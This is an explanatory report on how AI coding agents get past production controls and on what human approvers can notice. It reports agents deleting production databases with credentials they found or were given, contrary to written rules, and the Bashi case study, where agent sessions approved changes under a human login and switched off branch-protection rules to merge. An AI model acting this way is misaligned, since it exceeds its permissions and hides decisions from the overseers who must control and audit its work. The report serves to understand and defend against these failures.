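PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, stored its data with Railway. On 24 April, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. According to Railway's account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found a Railway token saved on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The agent had decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway offers tokens limited to one project or environment, but this one covered everything in the account.

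PocketOS had given its agent written safety rules, and the agent later wrote that it had broken every one of them, Notebookcheck reported. The company's founder, Jer Crane, put more of the blame on Railway. He objected that a single request could erase a volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Users had 48 hours to undo such a deletion if they made it on Railway's website, but deletions through its API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately.

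Railway later recovered the data. Jarmak describes what appears to be the same accident and says that nobody could recover the backups, which may have been true before Railway intervened. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to its API. An agent could still delete a database, but the owner would have time to reverse the deletion.

In July, a developer lost the database of a personal web project after deliberately connecting Claude Opus 5 to it, according to the developer's Reddit account, relayed in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The developer had let the agent run commands and correct the database's structure without asking. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of that structure. In the command, it entered the production database's address as that of the "shadow" database,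 a disposable copy that Prisma erases and rebuilds. The command wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools.

This agent stopped, checked the damage and told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Its report was more useful than the Replit agent's, but the data was already gone, and the backups restored only part of it. Requiring a person to approve each command might not have helped much either, because "migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison, and the developer would have had to notice that one address in the command was wrong.

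In all three accidents, the agent had a working credential and deleted data without deploying anything. The remedies differ because the credentials came from different places. Replit had built the database connection into its product, so separating the databases removed that connection for every user. At PocketOS, a token with narrower permissions would have limited the damage even after the agent found it. The developer of the personal project could have given the agent read-only access and kept permission to change data only for themselves.

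The Kiro outage at Amazon involves a similar dispute about access. Amazon says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of its 39 regions. TechTarget notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted a production environment. According to Engadget, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. But The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that the tools had an operator's permissions and that no rule required peer review. This is hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's report that Kiro's changes normally needed two approvals, unless that requirement did not apply to the engineer's role. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Such a rule still applies when someone uses a different tool or changes Kiro's default settings.

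Jarmak describes how an agent can do useful work without such access. An agent investigating a failed release can read the logs, the configuration and the running version, but cannot change them. If it concludes that a rollback is needed, it submits a request naming the service, the version to restore and the expected effect. A person or a separate policy system authorises that one operation, and the permission expires afterwards. None of the agent's credentials allow it to delete backups or shorten the time the company keeps them.

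A team can check these limits by using the agent's ordinary account to attempt a forbidden change, which the production system should refuse. The team should then confirm that the temporary permission allows the approved operation and nothing destructive beyond it. Watching the agent complete its tasks is a poor substitute for these tests. Jarmak cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues with 6,560 trials of tasks that contained planted risks. In about two-thirds of the trials, the agent completed the task but also did something unsafe.

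### What each layer leaves exposed

Instructions do not restrict what an agent can do with its credentials and tools. They are still worth writing because good instructions reduce the number of bad proposals that other controls and reviewers have to catch.

A hook applies only to actions taken through the software that runs it, so an engineer can still deploy from an ordinary terminal, and any other program with the right credential can deploy too. Anthropic's example also identifies each environment by the name of its deployment server, which is chosen by whoever adds the server. A server called "deploy-dev" could therefore point to production, so Anthropic advises having the production server check the ticket as well. An engineer can also change the script's result by altering the conditions it runs under. Even managed settings don't apply if a company distributes them through Anthropic's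 admin console and Claude Code uses a model through a provider such as Amazon Bedrock.

A pipeline rule does not cover releases that avoid the pipeline, such as the one the intruder published by hand at Cline. Its protection also depends on who holds the reviewers' credentials. GitHub (2021) added deployment approval to its API, so a program with a reviewer's token can approve a deployment without anyone clicking a button. An agent using an administrator's login may be able to override or change the rule. The protected environment also guards only the copy of the credential stored in it. If someone has saved the same credential among the repository's general secrets, a job that does not reference the production environment can use it without waiting for approval.

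Keeping credentials from the agent fails if one is stored somewhere nobody thought to look, as happened at PocketOS. Jarmak advises tracing indirect routes to access too, such as a role the agent can assume, a permission policy it can edit, or a service that will act for it. The second agent that Anthropic's incident-response agent approached is an example of such a service. Read-only access carries a separate risk because the agent can still reveal customer data in its output.

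A genuine approval can also give the agent's code the access that the company withheld from the agent. When the shop owner clicks "Approve and deploy", the job can read every secret in the production environment, and it usually runs deployment scripts from the version she just approved. If the agent wrote or edited those scripts, they run with the production credential.

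## Who gave the approval: agents acting through human accounts

Branch protection and protected environments require approval from a particular account, so they ensure a human decision only if a person controls that account. At Bashi AI, the credit-analysis startup, agents opened, approved and merged changes through the engineers' own GitHub logins. Manji, the company's technical lead, later compared GitHub's records with the transcripts of his agents' work to find out who had made each decision, but he could not tell for 71 changes that had passed the approval rule.

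The case matters for releases because merging a change into Bashi's production branch deployed it. The company was also preparing for a SOC 2 audit and planned to use the approvals as evidence that a second person had examined each change.

### One login for a person and his agents

Bashi's engineering team consisted of a lead and two software engineers. The lead ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. An "orchestrator" session tracked the work, wrote instructions for other sessions and merged finished changes. A "project-management" session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Other sessions each built one feature or handled one data task, and could start subagents for single steps.

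All of these sessions used the lead's GitHub login, which had permission to open, approve and merge pull requests and to change the branch protection rules. The engineers' agents used the engineers' logins, and no agent had its own account.

The rule on main and production required a passing run of a check named "test" and an approval from an account other than the one that opened the pull request. If one of the lead's sessions opened a pull request, an engineer's account had to approve it. If an engineer's account opened one, the project-management session could approve it through the lead's account. The rule therefore required two accounts but did not guarantee that two people took part.

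Manji associated 657 of the team's 786 merged pull requests (84%) with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming the agent as co-author, and the other 428 came from his own account, where agents did nearly all the work. He then searched the transcripts for commands that approved or merged a pull request and matched each one to the event that followed on GitHub. He checked 30 matches by hand and found one mistake. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the matching covers only 14 September to 16 October 2026, when the study ended.

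### Checking one merge

Manji also wrote an algorithm that uses GitHub's records to check whether each merge met the rule. On a protected branch, GitHub should already have blocked any merge that didn't, but the algorithm doesn't rely on the protection having been switched on, so it can find merges that bypassed it.

Suppose an agent opens the pull request for the shop's delivery charge through the senior developer's account. GitHub's records contain these events:

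| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:40 | The agent pushes version A |
| 09:52 | The required test passes on version A |
| 10:05 | The owner's account approves version A |
| 10:12 | The agent pushes version B, which corrects a rounding error |
| 10:13 | The required test starts on version B |
| 10:16 | The owner's account approves version B |
| 10:21 | The test fails on version B because a server is slow to respond |
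| 10:24 | The agent starts the test again on version B |
| 10:30 | The second run passes |
| 10:31 | The senior developer's account merges version B |

The algorithm goes through them as follows:

1. It takes the last version in the pull request, which is B, and the time of the merge, 10:31.
2. It collects the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before 10:31. There are two, both from the owner's account. An approval doesn't count if GitHub dismissed it or if the same reviewer submitted another review later, so only the one from 10:16 remains.
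3. It checks that this approval names version B. It does, so the merge meets the first condition.
4. It collects the runs of the required test on version B that started before 10:31. There are two, from 10:13 and 10:24. If there were none, the merge would fail.
5. It takes the run that started last and checks that it succeeded and finished before the merge. The 10:24 run passed at 10:30, so the merge meets the second condition.
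6. It passes the merge because both conditions hold.

If the team had merged at 10:28, the merge would have failed because the second run was still going, even though that run passed two minutes later. The merge would also have failed without the 10:16 approval, because the owner would then have approved only a version that the team didn't merge.

By default, GitHub's API returns only the latest attempt at each check. The algorithm retrieves every attempt so that earlier failures are still visible after a rerun. Analyzing all 786 pull requests took on the order of a thousand API requests, few enough for a team to repeat the analysis on a schedule.

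The merge would still have passed if an agent had submitted the 10:16 approval through the owner's login, because no step depends on who was using her account.

### 71 approvals with no known decider

Bashi tightened its rule in stages. The results below exclude 63 updates from a dependency bot, a program that proposes switching to new versions of third-party packages.

| Period and destination | Merges | Merges that met the rule |
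|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into main | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, into production | 3 | 3 |
| Enforced, into working branches | 7 | 1 |

During the setup period, administrators could merge without an approval and usually did, but the required test had passed before 379 of the 391 merges. From 3 October onward, the rule applied to administrators too, and every merge into main met it.

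For 192 of those 263 merges, the approval came from an engineer's account. The other 71 (27%) had only an approval from the lead's account, and the transcripts show that an agent session submitted each of those approvals. In 57 of the 71, the change also carried agent markers, so an agent had worked on the change and an agent had submitted the approval, while GitHub's record showed one employee approving another's work. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production.

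Manji warns that he had made the decision himself for some of these 71 changes, and the session only passed it on. For others, he left the decision to a session that he had told to review the change critically. He kept no record of which was which, and GitHub's records don't show it either, so nobody can now work out how many of the changes went in without a human decision.

Most of the approvals came through a script that approved a pull request only if all its checks had passed on the exact version being approved. This protected against approving the wrong version but otherwise added little, because the rule already required a passing test. Any further scrutiny came from the session's own review beforehand or from the lead.

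The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts don't all show independent human review, either. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines, and one engineer told him that agents read the changes and drafted the reviews, which the engineer checked before posting. Still, this engineer described a human decision behind each approval, while the lead could not say which of his own approvals involved one.

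These results come from one company, one repository and three people, and the approval rule was enforced for only two weeks. The author directed the agents, held administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and managed the two engineers he surveyed. His counts of approvals and merges depend less on his judgement, because he took them from GitHub's records and saved commands. But outsiders can't check them in full, because client confidentiality prevents Bashi from releasing the code or the transcripts. The study is strong evidence that an approval rule can work and still not show who made the decision, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

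No auditor has assessed the approvals yet. Manji expects an auditor to attribute them to him and to look at changes that reached production, which would include the 43. He plans to disclose in Bashi's description of its system that agents submitted the approvals.

### How merges avoided the rule

Most of the violations happened because the login that agents used to approve pull requests could also switch off the rule. On 25 September, one agent session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session lifted it, and that session and its subagents merged nine pull requests without approval before restoring it. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. During an emergency security repair that began on 30 September, scripts lifted enforcement before each merge and restored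 it right after.

Of the 18 merges that failed the check in the transition period, 17 went into main or production. Thirteen of those 17 were approved afterwards and four never were. One was a production release, in which a script run by an agent started a live deployment five hours before the approval. Bashi had recorded the emergency, so a person may well have ordered the release, but the approval came too late to prevent it.

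Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. The transcripts would not include changes someone made on GitHub's website. GitHub's audit log might have shown those, but Bashi's plan did not include access to the log through the API.

A different fault on 1 October let through four changes whose tests had not passed. Enforcement was off for the security repair, so the script that merged changes was the only remaining check. After someone or something reran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the required test's result, and treated everything as passed. The required test had failed on three of the changes and had not started on the fourth, but the team's log recorded all four as passing. The failures came from a date-dependent fault that also affected main, so the changes themselves may have been sound.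 Bashi has since made the script read the required test directly.

On 14 October, agents merged changes where the rule did not apply. They had built a redesign of the interface as a *stack*, a chain of eight pull requests, each built on the branch of the one below. An engineer's account approved all eight within ten minutes. The orchestrator then merged the upper seven in 58 seconds, starting from the top and merging each into the one below. Each merge changed the pull request below it, so six of the seven merges went ahead with an approval for an earlier version and before the required test had started on the new one.

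Those six tests passed about ten minutes too late to affect the merges. Bashi's rule covered only main and production, so merging into working branches did not break it. The final step worked as intended. When the combined change of 1,325 lines was ready for main, GitHub dismissed the earlier approval because the version had changed. The engineer's account approved again, the test passed, and then the change went in. GitHub's history attributes the seven quick merges to the lead, although an agent planned and carried them out.

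GitHub can also treat a conditional approval as unconditional. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that someone fix a figure that could otherwise be taken as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and the lead's account merged both changes without the fix. The engineer later opened a separate pull request to correct one of them. Manji advises reviewers to put conditions in a request for changes, which can block a merge, because the rule does not check the text of an approval.

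Written instructions did not fill these gaps. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests and opened another. The team wrote 45 standing corrections for its agents between 21 September and 8 October, but a technical control fully backed only three. Even the October enforcement would not stop an agent from merging an approved pull request that it had been told to leave alone.

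Manji argues that these weaknesses existed long before coding agents, when people shared logins, ignored written rules and wrote scripts that read the wrong status. Agents ran into the weaknesses more often because they approved and merged changes many times a day. He adds that a person with a similar script could have merged the stack just as fast, but such scripts were routine at Bashi.

### Who carried out the merge and who decided

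In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the history of 29,585 pull requests that involved five AI coding tools in public repositories. With Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests, but almost all the merges were made through people's accounts. Across all five tools, automated accounts made only 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges.

Even in those 54 merges, a person may have made the decision. In 33 of them, a person had completed a review before the bot merged the change, so the bot was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. An agent may have decided to merge them, or a person may have set GitHub to merge each change once its tests passed. The two cases look the same in the logs, which record who executed a merge but not who decided on it.

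Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on merges by autonomous agents, but Bashi's experience suggests the true number could be higher. Chung and Hassan identified agents from GitHub's label for bot accounts and from words such as "copilot" or "devin" in account names, so they would have counted an agent using an employee's login as a person. Their figure is therefore better evidence of how rarely automated accounts merged changes than of how rarely agents did. Most of the pull requests also date from the middle of 2025, before GitHub let Copilot approve changes.

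Tools differ in whose name they put on an agent's work. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, examined 121 documents, including manuals for Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code and the contract terms of seven providers. Copilot lists itself as the author of its commits and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code can reply to review comments under the user's account, with only a label in the text to show that an agent wrote the reply. Some of the confusion at Bashi could therefore arise even in a team that never deliberately shared a login.

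Farrag and Saber found no document describing a record that shows someone actually checked a change, although several providers' terms make customers responsible for checking. Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, even when they use a feature Cursor sells to evaluate pull requests and approve the low-risk ones. The finding covers documents rather than teams' practices, and Farrag and Saber report no case in which a missing record caused harm.

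GitHub keeps more information about agents that it recognises. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, an enterprise owner can review the last 180 days of an agent's activity. The log records that the actor was an agent, who initiated the event, and the agent session it came from, if there was one. These fields would have helped at Bashi only if the agents had used their own identities. They also wouldn't show whether the person who started a session had agreed to a particular approval.

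### Approvals that agents give openly

An agent can approve code under its own account instead of a person's. Copilot reviews code under an account whose name ends in "[bot]", so anyone who opens the pull request can see that its approval came from a program. According to GitHub, Copilot only leaves comments by default, and these don't count towards the required approvals.

Since September 2026, Copilot has also assessed in every review whether the change is ready to approve. This assessment alone does not affect the rule. If administrators have turned on the option to count Copilot's approvals, GitHub dismisses a Copilot approval when someone pushes new commits, as it does with a person's. A large company can forbid the option everywhere or leave the choice to each organisation or repository.

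GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can also automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent. If the approval option applies to those reviews too, Copilot could write a change and then approve it, even though an approval from the employee who requested the change would not count.

Copilot also reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenience that lets a team try out new instructions before merging them. But an agent could also edit the instructions in the same pull request as the code, for example by telling the reviewer to ignore the pricing rules. Administrators who limit Copilot's approvals to certain files would be wise to exclude the instruction files from that list.

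Farrag and Saber report that if a pull request changes the policy that governs approvals, Cursor's reviewer uses the version from before the change or, failing that, requires a person to review the request. But an automation with permission to approve runs under the login of the employee who set it up until the team moves it to a shared account, which can hide the agent's identity.

In the open-source project PyTorch, after a maintainer approves a change, an agent tries to get it through the automated tests and merge it. According to PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026), the approval covers the exact state of the code and the text visible on the pull request page at that moment. If anything arrives later from an untrusted source, the system stops. This keeps the maintainer's decision separate from the agent's execution of it. However, the agent can push its own changes, so the maintainer may not have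 seen every line that gets merged.

ZenBusiness lets an agent both decide and merge, but only for updates to third-party packages. Its *Toss the Keys & Don't Watch the Catch* describes a fixed list of actions the agent may take, including approving and merging, with everything else denied by default. A server adds the login token to each request after the request leaves the agent's restricted environment, so the agent never sees the token. No person decides on each overnight update, and because the company has said so, an auditor can ask whether the policy is reasonable. That is easier to answer than who was behind an approval months earlier.

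### Reserving approval for people

For companies that want each approval to represent a person's decision, Manji proposes first giving every agent role its own identity. GitHub supports this through separate accounts for automation, and other companies' agents can also work there under their own names. In an illustrative example from GitHub, a developer asks "@launchdarkly-agent[agent]" to set up a feature flag, and the agent submits an approval request if the target environment requires one.

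Even with its own account, an agent could approve a colleague's change on GitHub, because an identity with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews. Manji therefore proposes a *code owners* file, which names the people or teams responsible for each part of the code. The file would list only people, and branch protection would require an approval from one of them. Agents could still comment, push changes and merge approved work, but their approvals would not satisfy the rule.

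This works only if agents can't use the listed people's logins. If Bashi had adopted the file but left the lead's login with his agents, they could have kept approving changes in the lead's name. He also considered adding a session identifier to every review, but an agent that writes its own identifier can write a false one. A record of human approval is convincing only if agents have no access to the channel used to give it.

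Changing the protection settings should also be limited to people. At Bashi, this would have stopped agents from lifting the rule before a merge, although a person could still have lifted it in an emergency. Smaller permissions, such as dismissing reviews, need the same limit. In Cursor, an agent with approval rights can also dismiss other reviewers' reviews, including a person's objection. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) introduced a setting that limits dismissals to the users, teams and apps that an administrator chooses. To reserve dismissals for people, the administrator has to leave out the apps.

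Vendors sometimes recommend exceptions that weaken such rules. Farrag and Saber found that if a rule on who may author commits blocks Copilot's coding agent, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that may bypass the rule. Cursor's *merge queue*, which merges approved changes in order, needs permission to push to restricted branches or bypass their restrictions. A team that follows this advice should check what else the exception lets the agent do.

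GitHub can also require approval from someone other than the person who made the latest push. This rule might have blocked some of the 71 merges, because the lead's account had made the last push, usually just to bring the branch up to date, and then approved the change. Manji has not tested whether GitHub would apply the rule to such an update. He also suggests extending the approval and test rules to working branches if a company needs evidence for the merges there, and running his algorithm regularly with separate results for each branch.

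Most of these remedies are still proposals. During the study, Bashi had only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist in place: its merge tools read the required test instead of a combined status. Bashi ran the algorithm once. Three days after the study ended, agents still used the lead's account, the working branches had no protection and the rule about the latest push was off. Manji intends to introduce separate identities and the code owners rule before the audit. He also cites another project that gave its agent a separate identity in October after finding the same problem. No one has yet measured how well these changes work or how much they slow a team down.

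The shop's simplest option would be for the owner to approve each production deployment from her own phone, using a login she has never entered on a machine where agents run. GitHub's record would then be good evidence that she made the decision, though she might have based it entirely on an agent's summary of the change.

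## What the approver can notice

When the shop owner taps "Approve and deploy" on her phone, she *authorises* the release. She decides that now is a good time and accepts responsibility for the result. She may also have *inspected* the release for faults, but GitHub's record doesn't show whether she did. A human trigger guarantees only the authorisation. How many faulty releases she stops depends on what she can learn in the few minutes before she taps.

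### Reviews the approver may be relying on

The owner might skip the inspection because she assumes that somebody examined each change before merging it, which is often doubtful in public repositories. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. It found no recorded review for 61.4%. Agents alone had reviewed 22.7%, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

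In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost the same for the two groups, at 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the people's, so these figures don't show that people neglect agents' code in particular. The measure is also crude, because it misses a maintainer who reads every line and approves without commenting but includes one who types "lgtm" ("looks good to me") after a glance. Some of the unreviewed changes were also never merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which used the same 33,596 pull requests, reports that projects merged about 24,000 of them.

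People's comments did differ when an agent had written the code. In the shared projects, Duma and colleagues classed 26% of people's comments on agents' changes as instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on changes written by people. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or more instructions to the agent.

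A change can also go through review without anyone evaluating the part that matters. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files, which tell agents how to work on a project. In 69% of them, the instructions were part of a larger code change, and 67% added a new file, which had no earlier version to compare it with. The study uses the term "review hollowing" for a review that never evaluates the change to the instructions. An approver who sees the word "approved" beside such a change can't tell from it whether anyone evaluated the instructions.

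### Approving out of habit

*Approval fatigue* sets in when someone has approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading them. The best data on it covers agents' requests for permission to run commands. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. To find out whether people notice a dangerous one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about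 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the result when it made its automatic reviewer the default, and that reviewer had blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the drop from 17% to 5%, since the stakes were the same throughout.

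A release is a larger decision than a command, and people seem to treat larger decisions differently. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole pieces of work, which shows that they read plans closely enough to disagree with them. The figure doesn't measure how well they find faults, because some rejections must reflect a change of mind or a matter of taste.

People often say they want to be asked for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites an earlier study in which participants could set standing rules in advance and chose "ask" for most of them. Yet 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. An engineering team that votes for an approval step may therefore not be reading the requests a few months later.

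### Faults that look like finished work

An approver usually sees a list of passed tests and a description of the change, which amount to a recommendation to go ahead. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help and were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort. Refusing a release also takes extra effort, because the approver has to explain the refusal and wait for another version.

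Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Each of 36 participants built six small Python functions with the agent's help. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had told the participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study had a result. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

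In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but the extra check often couldn't have exposed the fault. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its work would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the fault in 35 cases and misread it in five of those.

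Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into repairing the defect. The six beginners fixed 17% of their silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only weak evidence that a team might become less careful again a few good releases after an outage. The tasks were also short, and some participants said the stakes felt low. An engineer responsible for a real product may take more care, but she also has far more than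 one function to examine.

An AI-written review can narrow what a person looks at. The experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gave some professional developers an automated review as a starting point, much as one engineer at Bashi checked reviews that agents had drafted. According to the summary in *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), the 29 developers concentrated on the places the AI review mentioned and overlooked problems elsewhere. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that they found more minor issues but no more of the severe ones, and that they saved no time. The AI reviewer was ChatGPT as it was in 2024. A current one would find more of the faults itself, but people might then be even less inclined to look beyond its list.

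### How long inspection takes, and what bundling does

An approver who spends six minutes on each release needs six hours for 60 releases, which is most of a working day. At 300 releases a day, the work takes 30 hours, or six hours each for five people. Six minutes is also a short time to review a release. Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent about that long, on average, on a single short function when they missed the defect. In Kraishan's data, which ends in July 2025, half of Claude Code's pull requests changed 495 lines or more.

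A team can reduce the number of decisions by putting several changes into one release, but each release is then more likely to contain a fault. If each of *n* changes has a probability *p* of a serious fault, and the faults are independent of one another, the chance that a release contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one change is sound, and raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* changes are sound. If *p* is 2%, the chance that all the changes in a release of 20 are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the chance of a serious fault is about 33%. For a release of 50 changes, the chance of a serious fault is about 64%.

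The table applies both sums to a team that produces 300 changes a day and has six hours for inspecting them.

| Changes in each release | Releases a day | Minutes for each release | Chance that a release contains a serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.2 | 2% |
| 5 | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 20 | 15 | 24 | 33% |
| 50 | 6 | 60 | 64% |

In every row, the approver has 72 seconds for each change, and the team should expect about six faulty changes a day. Bundling changes interrupts her less often but gives her no more time to read each one. If she could find 40% of the faults, roughly the rate in the Python study, the risk of at least one fault getting through would fall from 33% to 21% for a release of 20 changes, and from 64% to 45% for a release of 50. She would be unlikely to reach that rate with 72 seconds per change.

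The independence assumption is rarely true of changes that agents write for the same product. If an agent misreads the delivery rules and then uses them in five changes, all five are wrong. For the same average of 2%, such clustering means that fewer releases contain a fault, but those that do contain several. The formula also leaves out changes that work separately but fail in combination. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, raise a related concern about AI companies' internal use of coding agents. In the controls that these companies describe publicly, code review covers individual changes but not their cumulative effect. The person who starts a release is better placed to consider the changes together, if she has time.

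The 2% is also only an illustration. Kraishan looked for reverts, commits that undo earlier work, in the 90 days after each merge, and found a rate of 6.1% for changes by OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for changes by Devin and 11.5% for changes by people. These rates can't replace the 2%, because teams undo some changes for trivial reasons and leave some serious faults in place. But they show that *p* depends heavily on which agent wrote the code and what the team asked it to do. At Codex's rate, again assuming independence, a release of 20 changes would have a 72% chance of including at least one that the team later undid.

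### An operator who could not have written the code

Some approvers can't read code, so more time would not help them. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe one who ran a production platform for a healthcare practice. She had no formal training in software engineering, and coding agents had built the platform for her. It supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handled access control, backups and audits in the background. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

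She described each feature and approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote any code. The change then went through automated tests and a review by a separate agent that had not seen the development conversation. Next she tried the feature on a private staging system, and nothing reached production until she approved it. The agents had no access to production data.

This arrangement worked well for problems the approver could find by using the software, such as a misbehaving scheduling page. She couldn't see whether a backup would restore or whether an audit had run to the end, and the clearest failures happened in those areas. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so a missing check did not lower the rate.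 In the most serious incident, a monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations.

"All checks passed" on a green report could mean only that the checks still running had passed. The approver stopped trusting a test merely because it passed. Before relying on one, she had the fault it was meant to catch recreated and confirmed that the test failed. An approver can do this without reading the code, as long as they know what the test is meant to detect.

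Ferris and Bonilla also compared the project's checks with four outside references, including OWASP's lists of common security risks and the US health-privacy rules. The checks, which the project had built without consulting those references, covered 69 of the 84 items. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't establish that the platform was secure. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same problems it did. The case had one operator and no comparison, so it can't show whether her approvals reduced the number of faults.

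### Giving the approver a better chance

An approver who can't read everything needs to know what the release will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of showing people what an agent's request would do. Its 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent doing office work. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent had built a file from the raw invoice rows and now asked to send it. The recipient and the tool were both allowed, so the request looked fine to anyone who didn't know what had gone into the file. A release request such as "Deploy version 214" can likewise leave the approver unaware of what the release contains.

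Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

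Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the facts. The benefit of organising them around the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted estimate was 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. The consequence screen made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose releases are nearly all sound.

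For the shop, a summary of effects could be one line: "Orders to islands will now pay the mainland delivery charge." The owner would see the mistake immediately, even though every test had passed. The pipeline could produce this line by pricing the same sample orders with the live version and the new one and listing the differences. It should not rely on the agent's description of its own work, because the agent treats the charge as correct. Hossain and colleagues likewise built their summaries from a separate record of what the agent had done. They warn that a confidently worded but wrong summary could mislead people, and they have not yet tested how often reviewers would notice.

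A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A team that redesigns its approval page should therefore count the faults approvers catch rather than ask whether they like the page.

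The owner can do better by testing the release against something outside the code, such as the carrier's invoice. She could pick three addresses, write down the correct charges from the invoice, and place trial orders on the staging site. Writing the charges down first makes her less likely to accept a figure just because it looks plausible. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on an AI system's recommendation when they had to decide before seeing it, although they preferred designs without that requirement. For a backup, the outside test is to restore it and open the files.

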